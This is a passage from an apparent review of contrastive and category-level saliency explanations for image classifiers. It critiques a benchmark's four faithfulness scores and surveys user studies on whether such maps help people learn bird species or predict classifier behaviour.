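$$\mathrm{CGS}:\; \frac12\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)+\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j\in H}\big(f_j(x_\alpha)-f_j(x)\big)\Big)$$

| Score | Full name | Question it is meant to test |
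|---|---|---|
| CCS | Contrastive contrastivity score | Why sports car and not convertible? |
| CGC | Class group contrastivity | Why sports car and not other cars? |
| PGS | Pointwise group score | Why car? |
| CGS | Contrastive group score | Why car and not truck? |

Higher values are meant to be better on all four. For CGC, the experiments leave $A$ out of its own group, so the sum covers only the group's other members.

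The toy husky's only rival within its group is the malamute, so CGC is the average of the malamute's rise and the husky's fall. Hiding the eyes raises malamute from 0.119 to 0.499 and lowers husky from 0.879 to 0.499. Both changes are 0.38, so CGC is 0.38. Hiding the muzzle lowers malamute by 0.06 and husky by 0.44, so CGC is (-0.06 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.19, half its value for the eyes.

| Hidden feature | Fall in the husky probability | CGC for husky | PGS for dog |
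|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Blue eyes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

PGS makes the opposite choice, as it should, because the muzzle is what makes the animal a dog. Its formula is simpler than it looks. The members' probabilities add up to the probability of the group, so PGS is the fall in the group's probability divided by the number of members. (CGS for dogs against cats equals PGS in the toy classifier, because whatever the dogs lose the cats gain.)

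At least on this example, then, two of the new scores can tell the questions apart where ordinary deletion cannot.

### The benchmark

Elisha and colleagues count ten methods, five for convolutional networks and five for vision transformers, but only nine are distinct because Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) is on both lists. IIA extends Integrated Gradients by also integrating over layers inside the network.

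The other methods for convolutional networks are Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, which divides the model's output among the pixels using a rule from game theory. For transformers, they are attention rollout, a transformer version of Grad-CAM, Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability. Transformer Attribution combines attention with relevance propagation, and Generic Attention Explainability generalises it.

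The four networks are ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base, ViT-Base and ViT-Small, and the photographs come from the validation sets of ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO. VOC and COCO don't have ImageNet labels, so Elisha and colleagues used ViT-Base's top prediction as the label. They removed VOC pictures of horses, cows, potted plants and people, which have no matching ImageNet class.

Class A is the model's leading class, and class B is the next highest in the same WordNet group. The paper gives no rule for choosing the second group in CGS. For each question, the team adapted every method to the matching explained score. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, next to ordinary deletion, for which a low value is good:

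| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.42 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.51 | 14.73 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.66 | 14.59 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.90 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.53 | 18.45 |

On the transformers, IIA again leads on all four scores. Transformer Attribution comes second, closely followed by Generic Attention Explainability. Rollout and the transformer version of Grad-CAM score much lower. For ViT-Base on ImageNet, CCS runs from 20.12 for IIA to 12.49 for Grad-CAM, and PGS from 39.24 to 26.81.

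Elisha and colleagues attribute IIA's lead to its use of several layers, which lets it combine fine and coarse evidence, and the poor results of Integrated Gradients to its scattered maps. They infer that group questions are easier to answer faithfully than questions about a single class, because PGS and CGS are higher than CCS and CGC. They also suggest that one rival is easier to handle than a group of rivals, because CCS is higher than CGC.

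Three of the benchmark's four authors, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, co-wrote the paper that introduced IIA, the winning method. This overlap doesn't make the result wrong, but it makes independent replication more valuable, particularly because the benchmark team also adapted the competing methods to the new questions.

### Does the best method depend on the question?

In the ResNet-50 table, the five methods rank in the same order on all four new scores. Four networks, three datasets and four scores give 48 rankings in total, and all but one match the others for the same type of network. The exception is PGS for ConvNeXt on COCO, where Score-CAM ranks above Grad-CAM, 41.35 to 41.00.

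Ordinary deletion also gives nearly the same order. Grad-CAM swaps places with Score-CAM, and SHAP with Integrated Gradients, but IIA still ranks first, so a user who chose a method by deletion would have chosen IIA for every question. The benchmark results therefore provide little support for the claim that they "expose key differences" in how methods behave across reference frames and granularities.

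One explanation is that the methods really do rank the same whichever score is explained. A method that is good at tracing one score back to the image may be good at tracing any score, whether it is a husky logit or the difference between two groups. That would fit the principle that the explained score determines the question and the rest of the method can stay the same.

The other explanation is that the four scores mostly measure the same thing: how fast masking destroys the object. The first step already removes 10% of the picture, or about five cells of Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid on ResNet-50. A crest or a wing patch could disappear in that step, and the scores at the remaining eight steps would then reflect how quickly the rest of the bird disappears. In the toy classifier, ranking the eyes first gives a CGC of 0.38 at every step, while ranking the muzzle first gives 0.19 at the first step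 and 0.38 at the other two.

One could decide between these explanations by scoring the plain and contrastive Grad-CAM maps on the same contrastive question. If the contrastive map does better on CGC and the plain map does better on deletion, the scores can distinguish the questions. The published tables don't include this comparison because they test each question only with maps adapted to it. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Grad-CAM and Finer-CAM, and Xie and colleagues did so for plain and contrastive maps. Their results are narrower but more informative about whether matching the map to the question helps.

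IIA ranks first on every score except CDROP, where it comes third behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on both convolutional networks and all three datasets. Elisha and colleagues call this inconsistent with IIA's focused maps and take it as a sign that CDROP is flawed. Their argument depends on IIA having the best contrastive maps, which the scores were supposed to establish.

They suspect that CDROP penalises sparse maps. Its explicit penalty applies only when more than 5% of the pixels are salient. A very sparse map could still score badly, because the test would delete only a few pixels and the drop would be small. The paper doesn't report how many salient pixels IIA's maps have, so it is unclear whether this happened.

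In the transformer results, the gap between two methods is also oddly close to constant across datasets. On CCS, Transformer Attribution leads Generic Attention Explainability by exactly 0.23 points on all three datasets with ViT-Base, and by exactly 0.28 on all three with ViT-Small. On PGS, the lead is 0.62 or 0.63 with ViT-Base and 0.56 or 0.57 with ViT-Small. The scores themselves vary by up to 1.7 points between datasets. One would expect the gap to vary more across three different collections of photographs, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

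### Values above the ceiling

The claim that group questions are easier rests on comparing columns, and here the formulas and the published values conflict. PGS is the fall in a group's probability divided by the number of members. A probability can't fall by more than 1, and every group has at least five members, so

$$\mathrm{PGS}\;\le\;\frac{1}{|G|}\;\le\;\frac15$$

No map can score above 20% on PGS, and the ceiling for the ten-member car group is 10%. CGS has the same 20% limit because it averages two terms that can each reach at most one fifth. Yet every published PGS and CGS value is above 20%. In the table, IIA scores 46.17% on PGS and 36.42% on CGS, and even the weakest method, Integrated Gradients, scores 27.64% and 23.53%.

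The CGC values, by contrast, look too low. IIA scores 5.38, so the two terms inside the bracket add up to about 11 points. The rivals' term can't be very negative, because it averages over at least four classes that had little probability to lose. If the model starts at 80% for class A, the rivals share at most 20 points, so their average can fall by at most 5. Class A would then have lost no more than about 16 points while black pixels covered between 10% and 90% of the picture. In ordinary deletion with IIA, the average probability of the class is about 11%, a fall of nearly 70 points from the same start. The contrastive map ranks the pixels differently, but the gap is large for that alone to explain.

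The code may sum the probabilities of a group's members instead of averaging them. That would raise the maximum of both PGS and CGS to 100, and a PGS of 46 would mean that the group's probability falls by 46 points on average, which is believable. It would not obviously fix the problem with CGC. Summing the nine masking steps instead of averaging them would also make the high values possible, but CGC would then imply an even smaller fall. The November 2025 preprint by Elisha and colleagues mentions no scaling that would settle the matter.

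Even with the right scale, the columns would not be comparable, because their maximum values differ. Under the printed formulas, PGS and CGS can reach at most 20, CGC a little over 60 when a class has four rivals, and CCS 100. A higher number in one column doesn't mean that its question is easier. Until the team states how it computed the values, readers can't conclude from the benchmark that group explanations are easier than class explanations, or that contrasting a class with one rival is easier than contrasting it with many.

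This problem affects the ranking of methods within a column less, because multiplying every value in the column by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. But if the error depends on group size, large groups may count too much or too little.

### What an uninformative map scores on CCS

The other three scores measure changes from the original picture, but CCS doesn't subtract the original gap between the two classes. For the toy husky and malamute, that gap is 0.879 - 0.119 = 0.76. A map that hides only irrelevant pixels leaves the gap unchanged, so the map scores 0.76 if A is the predicted class and -0.76 if B is.

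The paper is ambiguous about which class that is. In its general set-up, A is the predicted class and B is the alternative, but its definition of CCS uses a map that explains "why class B is predicted over class A". The example beside the formula, "Why sports car and not convertible?", fits either assignment.

The toy classifier shows how much this matters. The test in the table hides one of the three features, then a second, and averages CCS over the two steps. The uninformative map ranks the features at random. In the first row, the correct map ranks the eyes last and leaves the muzzle and ears tied, so its score is the average over both orders of those two features.

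| Reading | Uninformative map | Correct map |
|---|---|---|
| A is predicted; the map marks evidence for B, the foil | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| B is predicted; the map marks evidence for B | -0.25 | 0 |
| A is predicted; the map marks evidence for A | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first case, a higher score is better, but a map without any information already scores about half as much as the correct map. The test also asks an unusual question, namely which evidence favors malamute over husky in a picture that the model classifies as a husky. In the second case, a random map scores below zero, and a positive score requires the foil to overtake the predicted class for much of the test. This second reading is unlikely because all 60 published CCS values are positive, between 12.49 and 25.45, so the foil would have to lead by 12 to 25 points on average while most of the object disappears.

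The third case is the natural way to combine the general set-up with the example question, but it gives better maps lower scores. The correct map removes the husky's advantage at once and scores 0, less than a random ranking. If the benchmark worked this way, IIA's 25.07 would be the worst result in its column, not the best.

The first reading fits the published values best, but the paper doesn't establish that it is correct. The paper also reports no random map as a control, so readers can't tell how much of a score of 25 comes from the map rather than from the model's initial confidence. Subtracting the starting gap would largely solve this problem, because a map that hides only irrelevant pixels would then score zero whichever class was predicted. Leaving the gap in doesn't change the order of the methods, since it is the same for all of them on the same photograph and network. However,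 it affects comparisons between networks and datasets, because a more confident model starts with a larger gap.

### Do black pixels distort the scores?

All of these tests judge a map by how the model responds to damaged pictures. A half-black photograph is unlike the training data, so the output may change because of the black area and not because evidence was removed. Contrastive scores are especially prone to this error because they count rises as well as falls. A black patch over a husky's muzzle might resemble the dark muzzle of another breed and raise that breed's score. CGC would then treat the covered region as evidence against that breed and score the map higher, even though the patch caused the rise.

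Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that black masking could cause such artefacts, but they report similar results on all four scores with blurring, uniform noise and inpainting, which fills the gap with matching texture. If so, their ranking of methods doesn't depend on masking with black. But they don't print those results, so readers can't check how similar they were. Their reply also doesn't settle whether any filler gives meaningful probabilities once most of the picture is gone. Giving more weight to the first few steps would reduce that problem and emphasise the small details that separate similar classes.

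Other teams could check both the masking and the scale of the values. Elisha and colleagues published the final version in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, and there seem to be no independent results with the four scores yet.

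## Do people ask these questions, and do the maps help them?

A masking test can show that a map reflects what drives the model's output, but not that anyone wanted the map or could use it. The practical case for contrastive and category-level maps also depends on three claims that each need their own evidence: that people's why-questions are contrastive, that users of image classifiers ask contrastive or category-level questions, and that a map built for a question helps the person who asked it.

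The claim about why-questions in general has the best support, which Miller reviews from philosophy and the social sciences. But his review is mostly about how people explain things to each other, and it doesn't show what someone looking at a classifier's output wants to know.

### What users ask of AI systems

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. (This is Sarah Miller, not the author of the review.) The researchers sorted questions users might ask into nine categories and put them on six cards. The designers reported which questions they had heard from users and, if there was time, ranked the cards, often putting the one about individual predictions first. According to the designers, users ask such questions when the system does something unexpected, which fits the idea that users are comparing the result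 with the one they expected.

"Why" and "why not" shared a card to save time, so the ranking can't show how much the contrast matters. Several designers commented that the available tools answer "why" but not "why not". One worked on a sales tool whose explanation gave a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, and she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction. Her question is a counterfactual about a different garment, although Liao and colleagues present it as an unmet need for "why not". Subtracting one class's logit from another's would not answer it.

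Some of these systems also seem to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether an item will sell or whether a delivery will be late. With two outcomes, the foil is the other one. An ImageNet classifier has 999 possible foils, and the interviews don't show which of them a user would have in mind.

There is even less evidence that people ask category-level questions. None of the nine categories concerns how broad the explained label is, perhaps because Liao and colleagues derived them from what existing algorithms could answer. But 46 of the 170 user questions they collected in the interviews fitted no category, and the new kinds of question they found among these didn't concern the breadth of a label either. They concerned changes to the system, follow-ups, the meaning of terms and other people's experiences.

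These are designers' reports of what users ask. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) instead reports interviews with users themselves, nine doctors and research nurses, about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. It lists five questions from one participant and classes four as "why" questions and one as a question about the output. That participant had extensive experience with AI systems, and the system was not an image classifier.

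Elisha and colleagues call their taxonomy "human aligned" in its title, but they report no study with users. They state that users "rarely ask only" why the model chose a class, and cite no source for this. They also suggest that clinicians might prefer explanations at the level of an organ and patients at the level of a lesion. The opposite seems just as plausible, since a radiologist choosing between two diagnoses may need the finer detail.

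### Teaching people to tell birds apart

The most direct tests of whether contrast helps come from machine teaching, in which a model's explanations help people learn a task. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) found that learners did better on average when the feedback highlighted the parts of a picture responsible for its label. The highlighting came from ordinary saliency maps, so to show that contrast helps, a contrastive map has to teach better than an ordinary one.

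Goyal and colleagues made that comparison with their region-swapping method. Participants assigned photographs of birds to one of two species, labelled Alpha and Bravo. In each session they first practised on nine photographs, with an example of each species alongside. After a mistake, they saw the regions found by swapping, a Grad-CAM map or only a message that the answer was wrong, depending on the condition. They then classified five more photographs from memory.

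Wang and Vasconcelos changed the feedback for their own method, SCOUT, by darkening everything outside the highlighted regions and telling learners to ignore the dark parts. They also chose two warblers that learners can't tell apart by colour alone. Vandenhende and colleagues used a similar procedure on 155 pairs of species, but blurred the rest of the picture. They replaced the species names with letters, because a name such as "red-headed woodpecker" reveals the answer.

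| Study | Participants | Test accuracy with contrast-based feedback | Test accuracy with other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 26 graduate students in machine learning | 78.8% | Grad-CAM 74.3%; no explanation 71.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues, second group | 9 people with no knowledge of machine learning | 72.4% | No explanation 61.7% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | Number not given with the results | 95% | Whole picture lit 77%; random regions lit 60% |
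| Vandenhende and colleagues | 25 crowd workers | Own method 80.5%; SCOUT 77.4%; region swapping 76.7% | Not tested |

Only the study in the first row compares contrast-based feedback with an ordinary saliency map, and its result is inconclusive. Goyal and colleagues report 51% statistical confidence in the advantage over Grad-CAM, so a gap of this size would appear about half the time even if both kinds of feedback taught equally well. If the students' roughly 160 sessions were split evenly, each condition would have about 270 test answers, and the gap would be about 12 answers. Goyal and colleagues call for further study.

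The gap between 95% and 77% in the SCOUT experiment is much larger. It suggests that highlighting the right parts of a bird helps people learn, and the poor result for random regions rules out the darkening as the cause. But the experiment used only one pair of species and had no condition with an ordinary saliency map. People might have learned the difference just as well from Grad-CAM if it had also marked the warblers' heads. SCOUT's lower accuracy across 155 pairs suggests that the 95% is partly due to the choice of pair, though the participants and pictures differed too.

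Vandenhende and colleagues ran a second test on pictures chosen to exaggerate their method's advantage in matching body parts. Learners' accuracy was 82.1% with their method, 64.3% with region swapping and 62.8% with SCOUT. The gap indicates that learners struggle when an explanation compares one bird's wing with another bird's head, but because of how the pictures were chosen, it is not a fair measure of which method is better.

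Comparisons do not always help. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews a sketch-recognition experiment in which Cai and colleagues found benefits from other explanations but not from comparative ones, which used other people's drawings as counterfactual examples.

The bird studies also measure what people learn about birds, not what they learn about the classifier. A hand-drawn circle around the right feature could teach people very well how to tell two species apart without explaining any model. If a classifier recognised a warbler by the leaves behind it, a faithful map would highlight the leaves, which would be a poor way to teach people to identify the bird.

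### Predicting what the classifier will do

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tested whether people understood the classifier itself. Their structured attention graphs build on the observation that a network can often recognise an object from any of several small regions. To make a graph, they divide a picture into 49 patches and search for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the model's original confidence. The graph shows up to three such sets and, below each one, what remains after removing one patch at a time, with the model's confidence at each step.

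In the main comparison, sixty engineering students were divided into three groups, which were given either the graph, maps from I-GOS (an ordinary saliency method) or maps from Grad-CAM. For each of ten pictures, students saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the classifier would more confidently assign the original label. Neither version appeared in the graph. Students with the graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM.

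Guessing would give 5 out of 10, so the two ordinary maps hardly helped. The students who used them were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, while those with the graph were less confident when they were wrong.

Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. One version lacked the links between regions, and the other lacked the highlighting of relevant parts of the graph when a student clicked on an answer. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full graph, so part of the graph's success comes from the interface. Students also took longer to read the graph than to read a saliency map.

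This is good evidence that an explanation designed for a question can help people answer it. The graph shows the model's confidence for many partly hidden pictures, and participants had to answer a question about other partly hidden pictures. But the question was about one class under two maskings, not one class against another, so the result doesn't show that contrastive saliency maps help. None of these experiments ran the equivalent test for contrastive maps, which would show people either a plain or a contrastive map and ask, for instance, whether hiding the eyes would turn "husky" into "malamute".

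### Convincing maps and useful maps

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, surveyed people who knew about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. Each survey had 24 questions and drew 20 to 25 responses. The study covered nine methods, including the contrastive version of excitation backpropagation.

In one task, participants saw an animal photograph and the maps for the model's top four classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 35.8% with contrastive excitation backpropagation, 23.7% with FullGrad and 22.2% with Integrated Gradients. The survey did not include ordinary excitation backpropagation, so we can't tell how much the contrast contributed.

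In another task, participants saw a misclassified photograph with two maps, one for the predicted class and one for the true class. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the maps justified the mistake. All nine methods averaged between 3.11 and 3.38, barely above the neutral rating of 3. Contrastive excitation backpropagation ranked seventh with 3.15, but individual ratings varied so much that the ranking means little. The weak ratings fit Miller's warning about placing two explanations side by side.

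People gave FullGrad the second-highest rating in this task, although they could not tell apart its maps for different classes. Ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether a map helps people.

According to Williamson and colleagues, the HIVE study by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) shows that visual explanations can raise people's trust in a model even when it is wrong. Williamson and colleagues use this to argue for more class-specific maps, since existing methods often produce similar explanations for right and wrong predictions. However, they tested their own method only with computed measures, not with people, and a more specific map of a wrong prediction could be more persuasive.

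The toy classifier shows why. The predicted class always has the highest logit, so there is always evidence for it over any foil. If the photograph showed a malamute with blue eyes, the map for "Why husky and not malamute?" would mark the eyes exactly as it does for a real husky. The map would correctly explain why the classifier predicted husky, but it would not show that the prediction was wrong.

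### Who chooses the foil?

Someone has to choose the foil before software can draw a contrastive map, and the user is the obvious person to do it. In teaching, this can take no extra effort, because when a learner gives a wrong answer, that answer is the foil and the true species is the fact. Liao and colleagues point out, however, that the outcome a user expects is often not available to the model, and they recommend interactive explanations that let users name it. Naming it takes time, and one of their designers reported that doctors most wanted a tool that didn't interrupt their work. If the user expects something that is not one of the classifier's classes, there is no logit to subtract.

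Experiments often use assumptions about users in place of real users. SCOUT takes its foil from the user, but in their automated tests Wang and Vasconcelos used a random class as the foil to simulate a beginner and a smaller network's prediction to simulate an expert. Their assumption that experts ask about similar classes is plausible, but they give no evidence for it.

The model's runner-up is a convenient default when nobody has named a foil. Elisha and colleagues use the highest-scoring other class from the same WordNet group, which limits the comparison to similar things but excludes foils from other groups. A runner-up is least reliable when the model is badly wrong. Xie and colleagues discuss a photograph of a padlock for which the model's top five labels were all wrong, so using the runner-up as the foil wouldn't answer "Why not padlock?".

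Designers can also fix the foils in advance. Williamson et al. and Vandenhende et al. take them from a record of which classes the model confuses, while Goyal et al. use lists of bird attributes to find similar species. The record of confusions needs no extra annotation, but the classes a model confuses may not be the ones a user finds hard to tell apart.

A poorly chosen foil can make a contrastive map more misleading than a plain one. Suppose a user expected the toy classifier to answer "Siamese", but the software picks malamute as the foil without saying so. The map marks only the blue eyes, and the user concludes that the eyes ruled out a Siamese. But the eyes count equally for husky and Siamese, and the muzzle made the difference. The plain husky map would at least have been brightest at the muzzle.

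### A map without its question

The same problem arises with granularity. A map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" could highlight the fur, although in the example of Elisha and colleagues, fur texture does not separate a dog from a cat. If the map is captioned only "husky", a viewer who wonders why the model classified the animal as a dog may conclude that the model uses fur to identify dogs. Someone testing the model might then look for failures by collecting pictures of dogs with unusual coats, although the coat has little to do with whether the model classifies an animal as a dog or a cat.

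Viewers can just as easily make the reverse mistake. A map for "Why dog?" may highlight the muzzle, and a viewer who reads it as explaining the breed would conclude that huskies have a distinctive muzzle. A masking test would not detect either mistake, because the map is faithful and the error is in the viewer's conclusion.

The fur example is hypothetical, and Elisha and colleagues did not test how often people misread maps this way. The closest evidence comes from Samuel and colleagues, whose participants picked the map for the true class less than half the time even with the best method. If people can't tell which class a map explains, they are unlikely to work out its foil or its granularity from the picture alone.

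A caption could supply the missing information. For example, "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" includes both the fact and the foil. A caption for a group would also need to list the members, because few viewers would guess that the WordNet group "car" includes ambulances. If the map explains the summed probability of all dogs, the caption should be "Why dog and not anything else?", because that probability already involves a comparison with the other classes.
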